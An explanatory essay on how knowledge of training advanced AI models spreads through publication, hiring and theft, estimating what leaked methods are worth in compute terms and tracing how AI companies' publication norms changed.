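# How knowledge of how to build advanced AI spreads, and the risk that it leaks

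## What a developer must know to build an advanced AI system

Advanced AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that learn from examples. Developers train them on an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, and the systems gain abilities such as answering legal questions and fixing bugs without anyone writing rules for those tasks. Training requires compute (the computing power of specialised chips), data, and methods, meaning the knowledge of how to turn chips and data into a working system.

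Compute is hard to move in secret because a leading developer's chips fill whole buildings and a government can stop a shipment of them at a border. Methods spread more easily, through published papers, products that outsiders study, engineers who change jobs, and sometimes break-ins. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed algorithmic secrets, models, training datasets and hardware among the things Chinese companies might acquire from American ones, but also warned against making policy as if Chinese progress rested on theft alone.

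Compared with compute, methods matter most to developers who are catching up, and those are the developers a leak would help. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 and found that training compute accounts for 80–90% of the differences in performance among the very best models. For developers behind the frontier, better techniques substantially cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

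### The stages of building a model

An AI model consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a single number, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The resulting file of weights is, for practical purposes, the finished model, so anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it.

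The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns broad knowledge; for leading systems this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, selected datasets or by rewarding good answers. After that they connect the model to other software, such as web search and content filters, release the product, and keep updating it. Assembling the chips, data and specialists for a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

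*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in making a language model with 32 billion weights at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Pre-training took about 47 days, including two short extra phases, one on maths, code and similar material and one on long documents. Post-training took about nine days. At $2 an hour for each of 1,024 chips, this comes to $2.75 million.

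That sum paid for carrying out a training recipe, the combination of data, settings, steps and techniques that a team uses to train a model. The Olmo team had worked out most of its recipe beforehand on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, but some searching continued during the run. For one step of post-training, the team did not know the best learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each adjustment, so it tried four values side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting cost about $74,000 in chip time at the same price.

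### What counts as a method

The fullest attempt to define this kind of knowledge is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It uses the term "algorithmic insights" for what others call algorithmic secrets, or simply methods, and defines them as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes compute, raw datasets and weights. It also excludes standard textbook knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation.

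They sort methods by where in the process each one does its work:

- Training methods improve the model before and during its main training. One example is the discovery that, for a fixed amount of compute, developers had been making their models too large and would do better to train smaller ones on more data.
- Post-training methods improve a model that already exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer.
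- Inference methods make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at the moment of use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word.

The categories overlap. RAND lists distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, both as a training method and as a way to cut running costs. The distinction still matters because training methods mostly help developers who can afford a large training run, while many post-training and inference methods work on a model that anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

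### What makes a method easy or hard to keep

Some methods get out within weeks, while others stay inside one company for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the difference to six properties, four of which affect how a method gets out.

*Size* is how much information someone would have to take to leak the method. A prompting trick may fit in a few sentences, which one person can memorise, whereas a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. *Access* is the number of people who need the method to do their jobs. A small research team can keep a secret, but most techniques are useful only once engineers and support staff have them, and each extra person is another possible source of a leak. *Medium* is where the method is stored, such as in source code, a design document, a slide deck or somebody's memory. *Observability* is how much an outsider can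 work out from the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, every competitor knows that this is possible, while a subtle training trick may be undetectable in the outputs.

The remaining two affect how much anyone else would want the method. *Transferability* is how well it works on other models, chips and tasks. The Olmo team's learning rate transfers poorly, since the best value has to be found again for each base model. *Shelf life* is how long the method stays valuable before something better replaces it or another developer finds it independently.

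RAND's authors see no strong link between how valuable a method is and how much information it takes to describe. Such a link would help defenders by making the most valuable methods harder to leak. The authors give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their view is informed opinion rather than measurement. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists, nearly all of them from security, and only one listed AI research as a field of expertise.

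Medium is the property that causes defenders the most trouble, because a single recipe usually exists in several places at once. The small language model SmolLM3 is a good example, because the AI company that made it, Hugging Face, published what most companies keep secret.

The recipe exists both as code and as a document. Configuration files on a public website set the exact share of each data source at each stage, and a training program applies them. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) explains that web text fell from 85% of the training data in the first stage to 63% in the last, while computer code rose from 12% to 24% and maths from 3% to 13%. The dataset is about 24 terabytes, but the proportions for mixing it fit on an index card. The document also gives the learning rate and the number of chips (384, for 24 days). The company remarked that getting such results would usually take "months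 of reverse engineering".

The staff knew the rest from experience, and they drew on it when training went wrong. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recounts that soon after launch, the graph of the model's errors looked noisier than it should have. Somebody recognised the pattern from a bug the team had fought a few years earlier, in which the program had shuffled the documents but not the passages within each batch. The team checked the new software and found a similar fault. Later, after a trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had done at the same point. The team had tested nearly everything else that was new, so they suspected the code that split the model across two chips. They found that it was giving both halves the same random starting numbers. They fixed it by replacing one line of code with two,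 then restarted training from the beginning.

This kind of skill, gained through practice and not fully written down, is called tacit knowledge. Some of it can be put into text, as a good deal was in the playbook. But published papers mostly record what worked, and a rival who stole only the configuration files would not have learned about the shuffling bug. Hiring the right engineer might make the files unnecessary. A company that secures only its code leaves its recipe exposed through documents and conversations, which is why RAND grades protection by the security of the whole organisation instead of setting a separate protection for each type of method.

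### Methods and weights

Model weights are also worth stealing, but they are useful in a different way from methods. A thief with a leading model's weights can run or adapt a working system straight away, without doing any research, though that one model will become outdated. A method doesn't provide a working system immediately, but the recipient can use it in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore argue that some methods are worth more strategically than any single model. Their example is someone who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly. That person would have had no new model to run, but could have made each later language model far more usable.

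A training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a recipient who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them. Few engineers may be needed. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Theft of weights and theft of methods can also overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to build the model.

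In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimated that a leading model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the key information worth stealing about 1 kilobyte, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The weights are therefore about two billion times larger.

The larger figure looks realistic. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, came to 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The smaller figure is harder to check because Dean stipulated it, counting a theft as successful if it obtains a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes that a company produced in the past month. Plenty of methods are bigger. For example, the training program behind SmolLM3 has 66,000 lines of code, which at 40 characters a line is between two and three megabytes, though this is still several hundred thousand times smaller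 than the weights of a leading model.

Two terabytes have to leave through a network connection or on a physical drive, and a company can limit the traffic out of its data centres so that copying takes long enough for somebody to notice. Such a limit doesn't stop someone from leaking information that fits in a paragraph. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at the leading American companies had broad access to this kind of information in early 2025, and that they could probably reproduce the important parts from memory.

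### What proliferation means

Proliferation is the spread of methods to new parties, who gain the ability to build advanced systems as a result. It includes open publication, such as a conference paper, as well as theft.

If this knowledge leaks, more people may gain access to dangerous AI capabilities. RAND researchers single out post-training and inference methods because they are cheap: a small team could use one to make a model with public weights more capable, without paying for a training run. That low cost would matter a great deal if the method happened to help with building weapons of mass destruction. A leak could also shorten a developer's lead. A developer who is a year ahead can spend part of that year testing a risky system before using it, but has less time to do so, and more reason to hurry, if competitors obtain the method behind the lead.

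Proliferation can also be beneficial. It brings competition to a market with few sellers, and a technique that improves medical reasoning does more good the more people have it. Hugging Face began training open models after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared because it was concerned that the knowledge would stay inside a few industry laboratories. Ettinger and colleagues published their whole process partly so that other scientists could trace a model's reasoning back to the data it came from. RAND's researchers take no side on whether the spread of broad improvements is good or bad for society, and they expect that the answer may change as AI systems gain new capabilities.

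## What a leaked method is worth to whoever receives it

Whoever receives a better method can get the same result with less compute. Researchers have estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed, which makes it possible to roughly estimate what a leaked method is worth.

### Counting a leak in months

A developer whose methods need only a third of the usual chips for a given result can match a rival with three times the chips and ordinary methods. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that leading developers' training compute has grown about fivefold a year and the efficiency of their methods about threefold, so their effective compute has grown more than tenfold a year.

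The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Each halving lets the same chips do twice as much, so at that pace, someone who obtains methods m months ahead of their own multiplies their effective compute by 2^(m/8).

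Four months of progress in methods is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute, and a year of progress to about 2.8 times as much. A company that spends $100 million a year on compute would gain as much from a leak of four months of progress as from roughly $40 million of extra chips. For a company that spends $10 billion a year, the same leak would be worth about $4 billion.

The same formula converts a shortage of chips into months of progress in methods. A tenfold gap in compute equals 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months. So a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would need methods 27 months ahead of the leader's to match it. A leak from the leader can't provide such methods, because at best it gives the recipient the methods the leader already has.

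### Newer estimates

The eight-month figure covers progress only up to 2023. Most newer estimates are faster, and all of them are very uncertain. Ho reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including error bars, they ranged from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold gain each year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

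*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, tracks the smallest amount of compute that anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. It estimates that the compute needed fell 60-fold a year when the results are averaged with subjective weights, and 16-fold a year at the median. This approach suits the question of leaks fairly well, because it measures how fast the compute needed to reach an *existing* level falls, which is what a developer who is catching up needs to know.

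Other estimates are closer to the historical rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used two families of Meta's models as yardsticks and produced central estimates of four to eight times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his guess alongside two other figures of about three. One of those is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which concerns the cost of running models. It took the fall in the price of using downloadable models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware.

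The choice of estimate changes the value of a leak a great deal:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Value of four months of methods | Months of methods equal to a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 1.3× | 40 |
| Average for 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.4× | 27 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.2× | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.5× | 10 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 3.7× | 7 |
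| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 3.9× | 7 |

The range is so wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to fit trend lines to a few data points. One such line implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Ho also accepts a criticism of his earlier study, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is also a problem for studying leaks, because developers with equally good methods would have nothing to gain from each other's.

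Much of the gain may come from better data. Ho thinks this plausible because the basic design of language models has changed too little since 2019 to explain such large savings, while developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and machine-written text. A leaked filtering technique would pass on part of that gain, but the recipient would still have to buy or produce the data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

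### A few large discoveries

The formula spreads progress evenly over the months, but real discoveries are much less regular. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular methods. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their benefits also overlapped, so combining them cut compute by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Someone who steals several methods will therefore probably gain less than the product of their separate benefits.

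The team then compared the transformer at different sizes with the LSTM, the standard network design for language before 2017. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. Its advantage grows with scale, a pattern that most of the smaller improvements didn't show.

Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM, or nearly twelve doublings. About ten of those doublings came from two discoveries, the transformer and the finding that developers should train smaller models on more data.

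Ho points out that the study's conclusions extrapolate to about 100,000 times the compute that the team tested. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Olmo 3. Ho finds the argument suggestive and would like to see someone repeat the work at larger scale. The study also stops in 2023, before companies began selling models that reason at length.

If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, the contents of a leak matter more than the number of months it covers. Four months of ordinary refinements might be worth less than the factor of 1.4, because most refinements are small and they overlap. A leak of the transformer before its publication in 2017 would have been worth far more. Both of the large discoveries are now public, so a thief today would mostly find refinements, unless a company has another large discovery it hasn't published. OpenAI,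 for example, was for a while the only company with the method for training models to reason. That method was as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests, according to work listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The value of a leaked method also depends on the size of the recipient's training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency in a run of 10^15 calculations and multiplies it a thousandfold in a run of 10^25. A large company would gain far more from such a method than a university group would. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress they studied could improve efficiency by a factor of only 20 in very small training runs, compared with thousands at the frontier.

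The value of a leaked method also depends on what the recipient already uses. The efficiency of recent models relative to the LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer is constant at about a factor of two. A company that already trains transformers would therefore get only that factor of two from learning how the newer models work.

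### How long leads last

Outsiders can't directly observe how long a company stays ahead on methods, but they can see how long an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, takes to match the best closed models.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months on average. Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months. The lag depends on what counts as catching up, because every model's score has a margin of error. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the data. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher lengthened the lag to six months.

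*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Other major open models since 2024 arrived between 71 and 175 days after the first closed model with the same score.

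These figures may understate how far open models lag, because developers can more easily tune a model to a test when its questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. For particular skills, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government finding of four to seven months in hacking ability.

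If a rival's capabilities lag the leader's by four months, the leader's methods may have stayed secret for less time than that, because the rival also needs time to train a model. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis of how smaller companies keep up, Ho supposes that a new training run lasts about three months. A rival that learned all the leader's methods on the day of a launch would then still be three months behind.

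The lag is shorter than the lead in methods for two other reasons. It is measured from a model's release, and the company may have had the method for much longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Competitors can also train on a released model's outputs, which transfers some of its abilities without revealing how the leader produced them.

A comparison of two models shows how much else affects the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI scored the two at 148 and 150, with overlapping margins of error, and estimated that Kimi had used about an eleventh of the training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. At the historical rate of progress, six months of better methods would cut the compute needed by less than half. Faster progress, training on other models'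 outputs, tuning to tests and errors in the estimates would have to explain the rest of the difference.

The lag also reflects business decisions. OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some models while keeping their strongest ones closed, so a company's open models can lag behind its closed ones even though it knows how to build both.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety and regularly talks to company staff, gives a more direct estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He guessed that access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the employees he asked gave a similar median figure. He was judging how much the access would help him make AI go well. He put most weight on how companies train models to behave and how the companies respond to problems, and ranked algorithms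 and network designs as historically the least important.

Shlegeris sets aside data mixes and training settings because they reveal little about safety, but a company trying to build a rival model would want them. He also hears a lot of industry gossip, so an outsider with fewer contacts would gain more from a leak. It would be a misuse of his 2.5-month estimate to put it into the leak formula, which would give a factor of 1.24.

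### What the recipient has to add

A recipient needs enough compute to use a leaked method. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. At that quarter's rate, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's compute would spend about $4 billion a year.

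In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asked whether companies in that position could make up the difference by using their chips better. Copying clearly helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that something works persuades others to put effort into it, even before they know the details.

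But copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can read everything the field publishes and study every product on sale. One reason is that small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. This suggests that a leaked list of which ideas survived large tests could be worth more than the ideas themselves, many of which a competent rival will already have thought of. The results of failed experiments would also be useful, because the recipient could avoid repeating them.

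Knowledge also flows to the leading companies. They read their smaller rivals' publications, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical reports, and can try any new technique with more chips. They also hire the smaller companies' researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. A smaller company may therefore obtain a method but struggle to keep the people who could make it work.

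Ho concluded that neither invention nor copying was likely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. He thought training on the leaders' outputs was more promising and might narrow the gap several-fold. He acknowledged that the evidence was thin, but the conclusion about copying follows from the arithmetic, since a company that obtains all of the leader's methods still has only a tenth of the leader's chips.

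### Catching up and getting access

Whether a leak matters depends partly on whether the concern is who is ahead or who can build a dangerous system at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training that help to separate these concerns. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with its existing budget (the performance effect).

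Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and a year of progress makes training 2.8 times as efficient. A developer with about $35 million can now build an equally good model, and a developer with $100 million can build one that would have cost $280 million the year before. Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

Pilz, Heim and Brown were writing about progress that all developers share. A leak is different because the leader already has the method, so only the recipient gains. Suppose the leader has ten times the chips and a one-year lead in methods, which multiplies its effective compute by 2.8. Its total advantage in effective compute is 28-fold. If every method leaks, that drops to tenfold. The leader is still well ahead, and it immediately begins to build a new lead in methods unless the leak continues.

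That is some comfort to a company worried about its competitors, but much less to a government worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the leader's better model does not stop a smaller developer from reaching the dangerous level. Pilz, Heim and Brown expected that governments would have to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, for example by building defences while only large developers have them. A leak leaves less time to do this. However, if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a leak helps small groups less than it helps big companies, and access spreads more slowly than the formula implies.

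### Whether written knowledge is enough

These calculations assume that the recipient can use what it receives. If using it takes a lot of tacit knowledge, a stolen document is worth less than it appears. The best-known evidence on this comes from nuclear weapons.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with weapons designers and the history of several countries' programmes. They argued that designing a bomb depends on judgement that people learn by working with experienced designers and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation with all the documents would still have to reinvent part of the skill.

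Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists followed that design and tested their own bomb in August 1949. This took them about four years even with the description, while the Americans had taken about three without one. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took more than five years to test a bomb after its government decided to build one in 1947. These delays can't be attributed to missing tacit knowledge alone, because the Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, which it would have had to do however good the description was.

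The Nth Country Experiment is evidence for the opposite view. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources alone. Three people took part, two at a time. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test in writing and the laboratory's specialists sent back the likely result. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb. Officials later told them it would have worked.

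The two sources conflict less than they first appear to. The Livermore physicists produced a design on paper and never had to cast plutonium, machine parts or build a weapon that a military could rely on. They also had experts to supply test results. Their success shows that capable people can rebuild a good deal of design knowledge without a teacher. It is only weak evidence about production, which requires much of the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

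The comparison with AI holds in some respects. An AI recipient also needs a scarce physical input, chips instead of plutonium, which the design doesn't provide. Practical experience also saves time, as it did when the SmolLM3 team recognised its shuffling bug.

But software is a larger part of AI production than of nuclear weapons production. Unlike a machinist's skill with plutonium, the skill that engineers build into a training program is copied along with the program. In 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training very large language models. Meta and the Israeli company AI21 Labs later used it to build models on the scale of GPT-3 without having to solve all the same engineering problems themselves.

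Mistakes are also quicker to find in AI than in a nuclear programme, which gets few full tests. An AI team can watch its model's errors during training and try a change on a small model the same day. Some methods help only at large scale, though, and to check that one of these works, a recipient must either run a very expensive experiment or rely on someone who has already run one. AI is also starting to supply some of the engineering skill. Epoch AI found that people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

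The greatest difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be how quickly the knowledge becomes outdated. A bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy a city, so the Soviet Union got a working weapon despite a four-year delay. In AI, at the historical rate, the compute needed for a given result halves six times in four years, so a recipient that took that long to master a method would need 64 times as much compute as a developer using current methods. Tacit knowledge therefore gives a leading company more protection against competitors than it gave the first nuclear powers. It gives much less protection against someone who only wants to reach a fixed and dangerous level of capability, because an old method is enough for that.

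## Publishing methods or withholding them

Developers choose which of their methods to publish. Machine-learning researchers used to publish almost everything. Google described the transformer in an ordinary paper in 2017, and in 2022 DeepMind published its finding that developers should train smaller models on more data. The leading companies now keep most of their training methods secret, which also limits what governments and outside scientists can learn about the risks.

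### What readers get from a release

Readers learn from a technical report which ideas worked and, if the developer shared them, which settings it used. Released code saves them from having to implement those ideas themselves and often contains small fixes that nobody documented. Weights give them a working model but few clues about how the developer made it. A fully open project provides all of these and the training data.

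Three well-known releases differ in how much they included:

| | Olmo 3 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (2024–25) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | Full | Full | Only that it is a transformer |
| Training settings | Full | Most for V3, some for R1 | None |
| Data | The text itself and its proportions | Total amount and a general description | General description |
| Training code | Full | A few components | None |
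| Weights | Final and intermediate | Final | None |
| Failed attempts | Some | Two, briefly | None |

The Allen Institute published about six trillion tokens of training text for Olmo 3, along with snapshots of the model from different points in its training. Another laboratory can take a snapshot from halfway through, change the rest of the training recipe, and see what difference that makes, without paying to repeat the first half.

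DeepSeek published V3's weights in December 2024 with an unusually detailed report. The report gave the learning rate for each stage and the batch size, meaning how many passages the model processes between adjustments, which rose from 3,072 to 15,360. DeepSeek disclosed little about the data beyond the total, 14.8 trillion tokens, and an increase in the share of maths and code. It put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs, so readers could not tell how much the method had cost to develop.

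A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The team had started from V3, given it problems with checkable answers and used reinforcement learning to reward the correct ones. They also described two approaches that had failed: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through many possible next steps. Companies rarely publish failures like these, although knowing about them can save other teams months of work. DeepSeek withheld the training problems and most of the code, which other teams would still need to build a competitive model. Within days Hugging Face had started a project to reconstruct both, and a group at Berkeley had used the published idea to reproduce the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computing.

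OpenAI's report on GPT-4 runs to almost a hundred pages, nearly all of them on test results and risks. But rivals still learned from it that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute, so they knew that such predictions were possible and worth working on.

### How the norms changed

OpenAI departed from the usual practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code, because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This approach became known as staged release.

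In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full model that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. AI21 Labs, which had a similar model, kept to OpenAI's timetable out of respect for its colleagues there, although it didn't think the risks justified waiting. Staged release gave researchers nine months to look for misuse, but it could hardly have given them much longer, because other developers could already learn from the paper what to build.

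In 2020, OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model. The GPT-3 paper still described the methods in detail, listing the network's dimensions, the learning rate, the batch size and the share of training data from each source.

Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, later studied how much such disclosures had helped others. His 2022 study, *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, covered nine models similar to GPT-3. Developers had almost always published their training settings, while five of the nine had not released their training code and only one had released its full dataset. Cottier then estimated what OpenAI's choices had meant for two projects that set out to copy GPT-3, one by Meta and one by EleutherAI, a group made up mostly of part-time volunteers:

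| OpenAI's choice | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Published its training settings | Saved 8% of the compute needed to copy GPT-3, or about $440,000 | 1–20% |
| Published its training settings | Shortened EleutherAI's project by two weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Withheld its training code | Lengthened EleutherAI's project by two months | 1–6 months |
| Withheld its training code | Lengthened Meta's project by two weeks | 1–6 weeks |

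These are educated guesses. Cottier reached the 8% by first estimating that the search for good settings takes about 16% of a project's compute, based on his own intuition and the view of one researcher who had trained large models. He then halved that figure because settings published for other models would have been a partial substitute.

Withholding code delayed the volunteers about four times as long as it delayed Meta, which had a larger, more experienced staff. If that pattern is general, keeping code private mostly slows small groups, and a company that wants to hold back its largest competitors has to keep its settings and ideas private too.

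Cottier also asked why companies released so much. Published details make results more credible, and good researchers want to work where they can publish. Companies had commercial motives too. For example, Nvidia released its Megatron training program, which encourages people to buy its chips, but not the model it had trained. Some companies had noncommercial reasons for withholding models. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google had kept its language models private, and that her managers were genuinely worried about misuse.

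He gave a 70% chance that in each following year the top three developers would publish less than they had before. About three months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its data or how it was trained, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

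Google also tightened its publication rules. *The Washington Post* reported that in 2023 Google told its AI researchers to publish work only after the company had turned it into products. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had added layers of review and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Open-weight models take about four months on average to match the best closed ones, so after a six-month delay, competitors may have already found a paper's method or may no longer need it.

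By 2026 the leading companies were publishing long accounts of their models' risks but very little about how they trained them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Full training recipes now come mainly from non-profits and smaller companies, such as the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish model weights and selected methods.

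### Arguments for publishing

Other researchers can check a published method and find faults in it. When Meta released its copy of GPT-3, its researchers complained that restricted access had made it harder to study why such models produce biased or toxic text. Much of this research doesn't require knowing the method, though. Cottier thought that paid access to closed models was already enough for a large share of it, and researchers can do more with the weights. They need the training data to study where a behaviour came from, such as whether a model solved a maths problem or had seen the answer during training.

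Openness also lets more people work on safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and developers now widely use it to make models refuse dangerous requests. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that it became a commercial success. A company that published only its safety methods would have struggled to decide whether to publish this one.

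In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about a developer's science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and expected the consequences to differ. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed good to him in both the short and the long run, while openness about science and code seemed mostly good in the short run. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so society loses something when a company keeps one secret, although the company may have funded the research because it hoped to profit from that secret.

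Bostrom also considered whether openness would prevent one group from controlling a very powerful technology. If everyone has the same methods, no company can monopolise AI by being the only one that knows how to build it. Critics can reply that compute then decides who leads, so publication mostly spreads power among companies that are already large. That still has some value, because power is harder to abuse when five companies share it than when one holds it all, but it gives universities and small countries little influence.

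The argument that openness helps defenders comes from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, and once a patch exists, everyone can install it.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against applying this reasoning to AI without checking that it fits. They set out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if it brings more people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and spreads easily. Software fixes usually spread easily, but a method for mass-producing persuasive lies exploits human judgement, which cannot be patched.

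Training methods do poorly by these standards, because publishing a way to train models at half the cost doesn't reveal a flaw that defenders can repair. Defenders benefit only if they use the method themselves, for instance to train a model that finds bugs before attackers do. That benefit can be large for a software company with money and skilled staff, but a hospital running old software gains less, since somebody still has to install the repairs.

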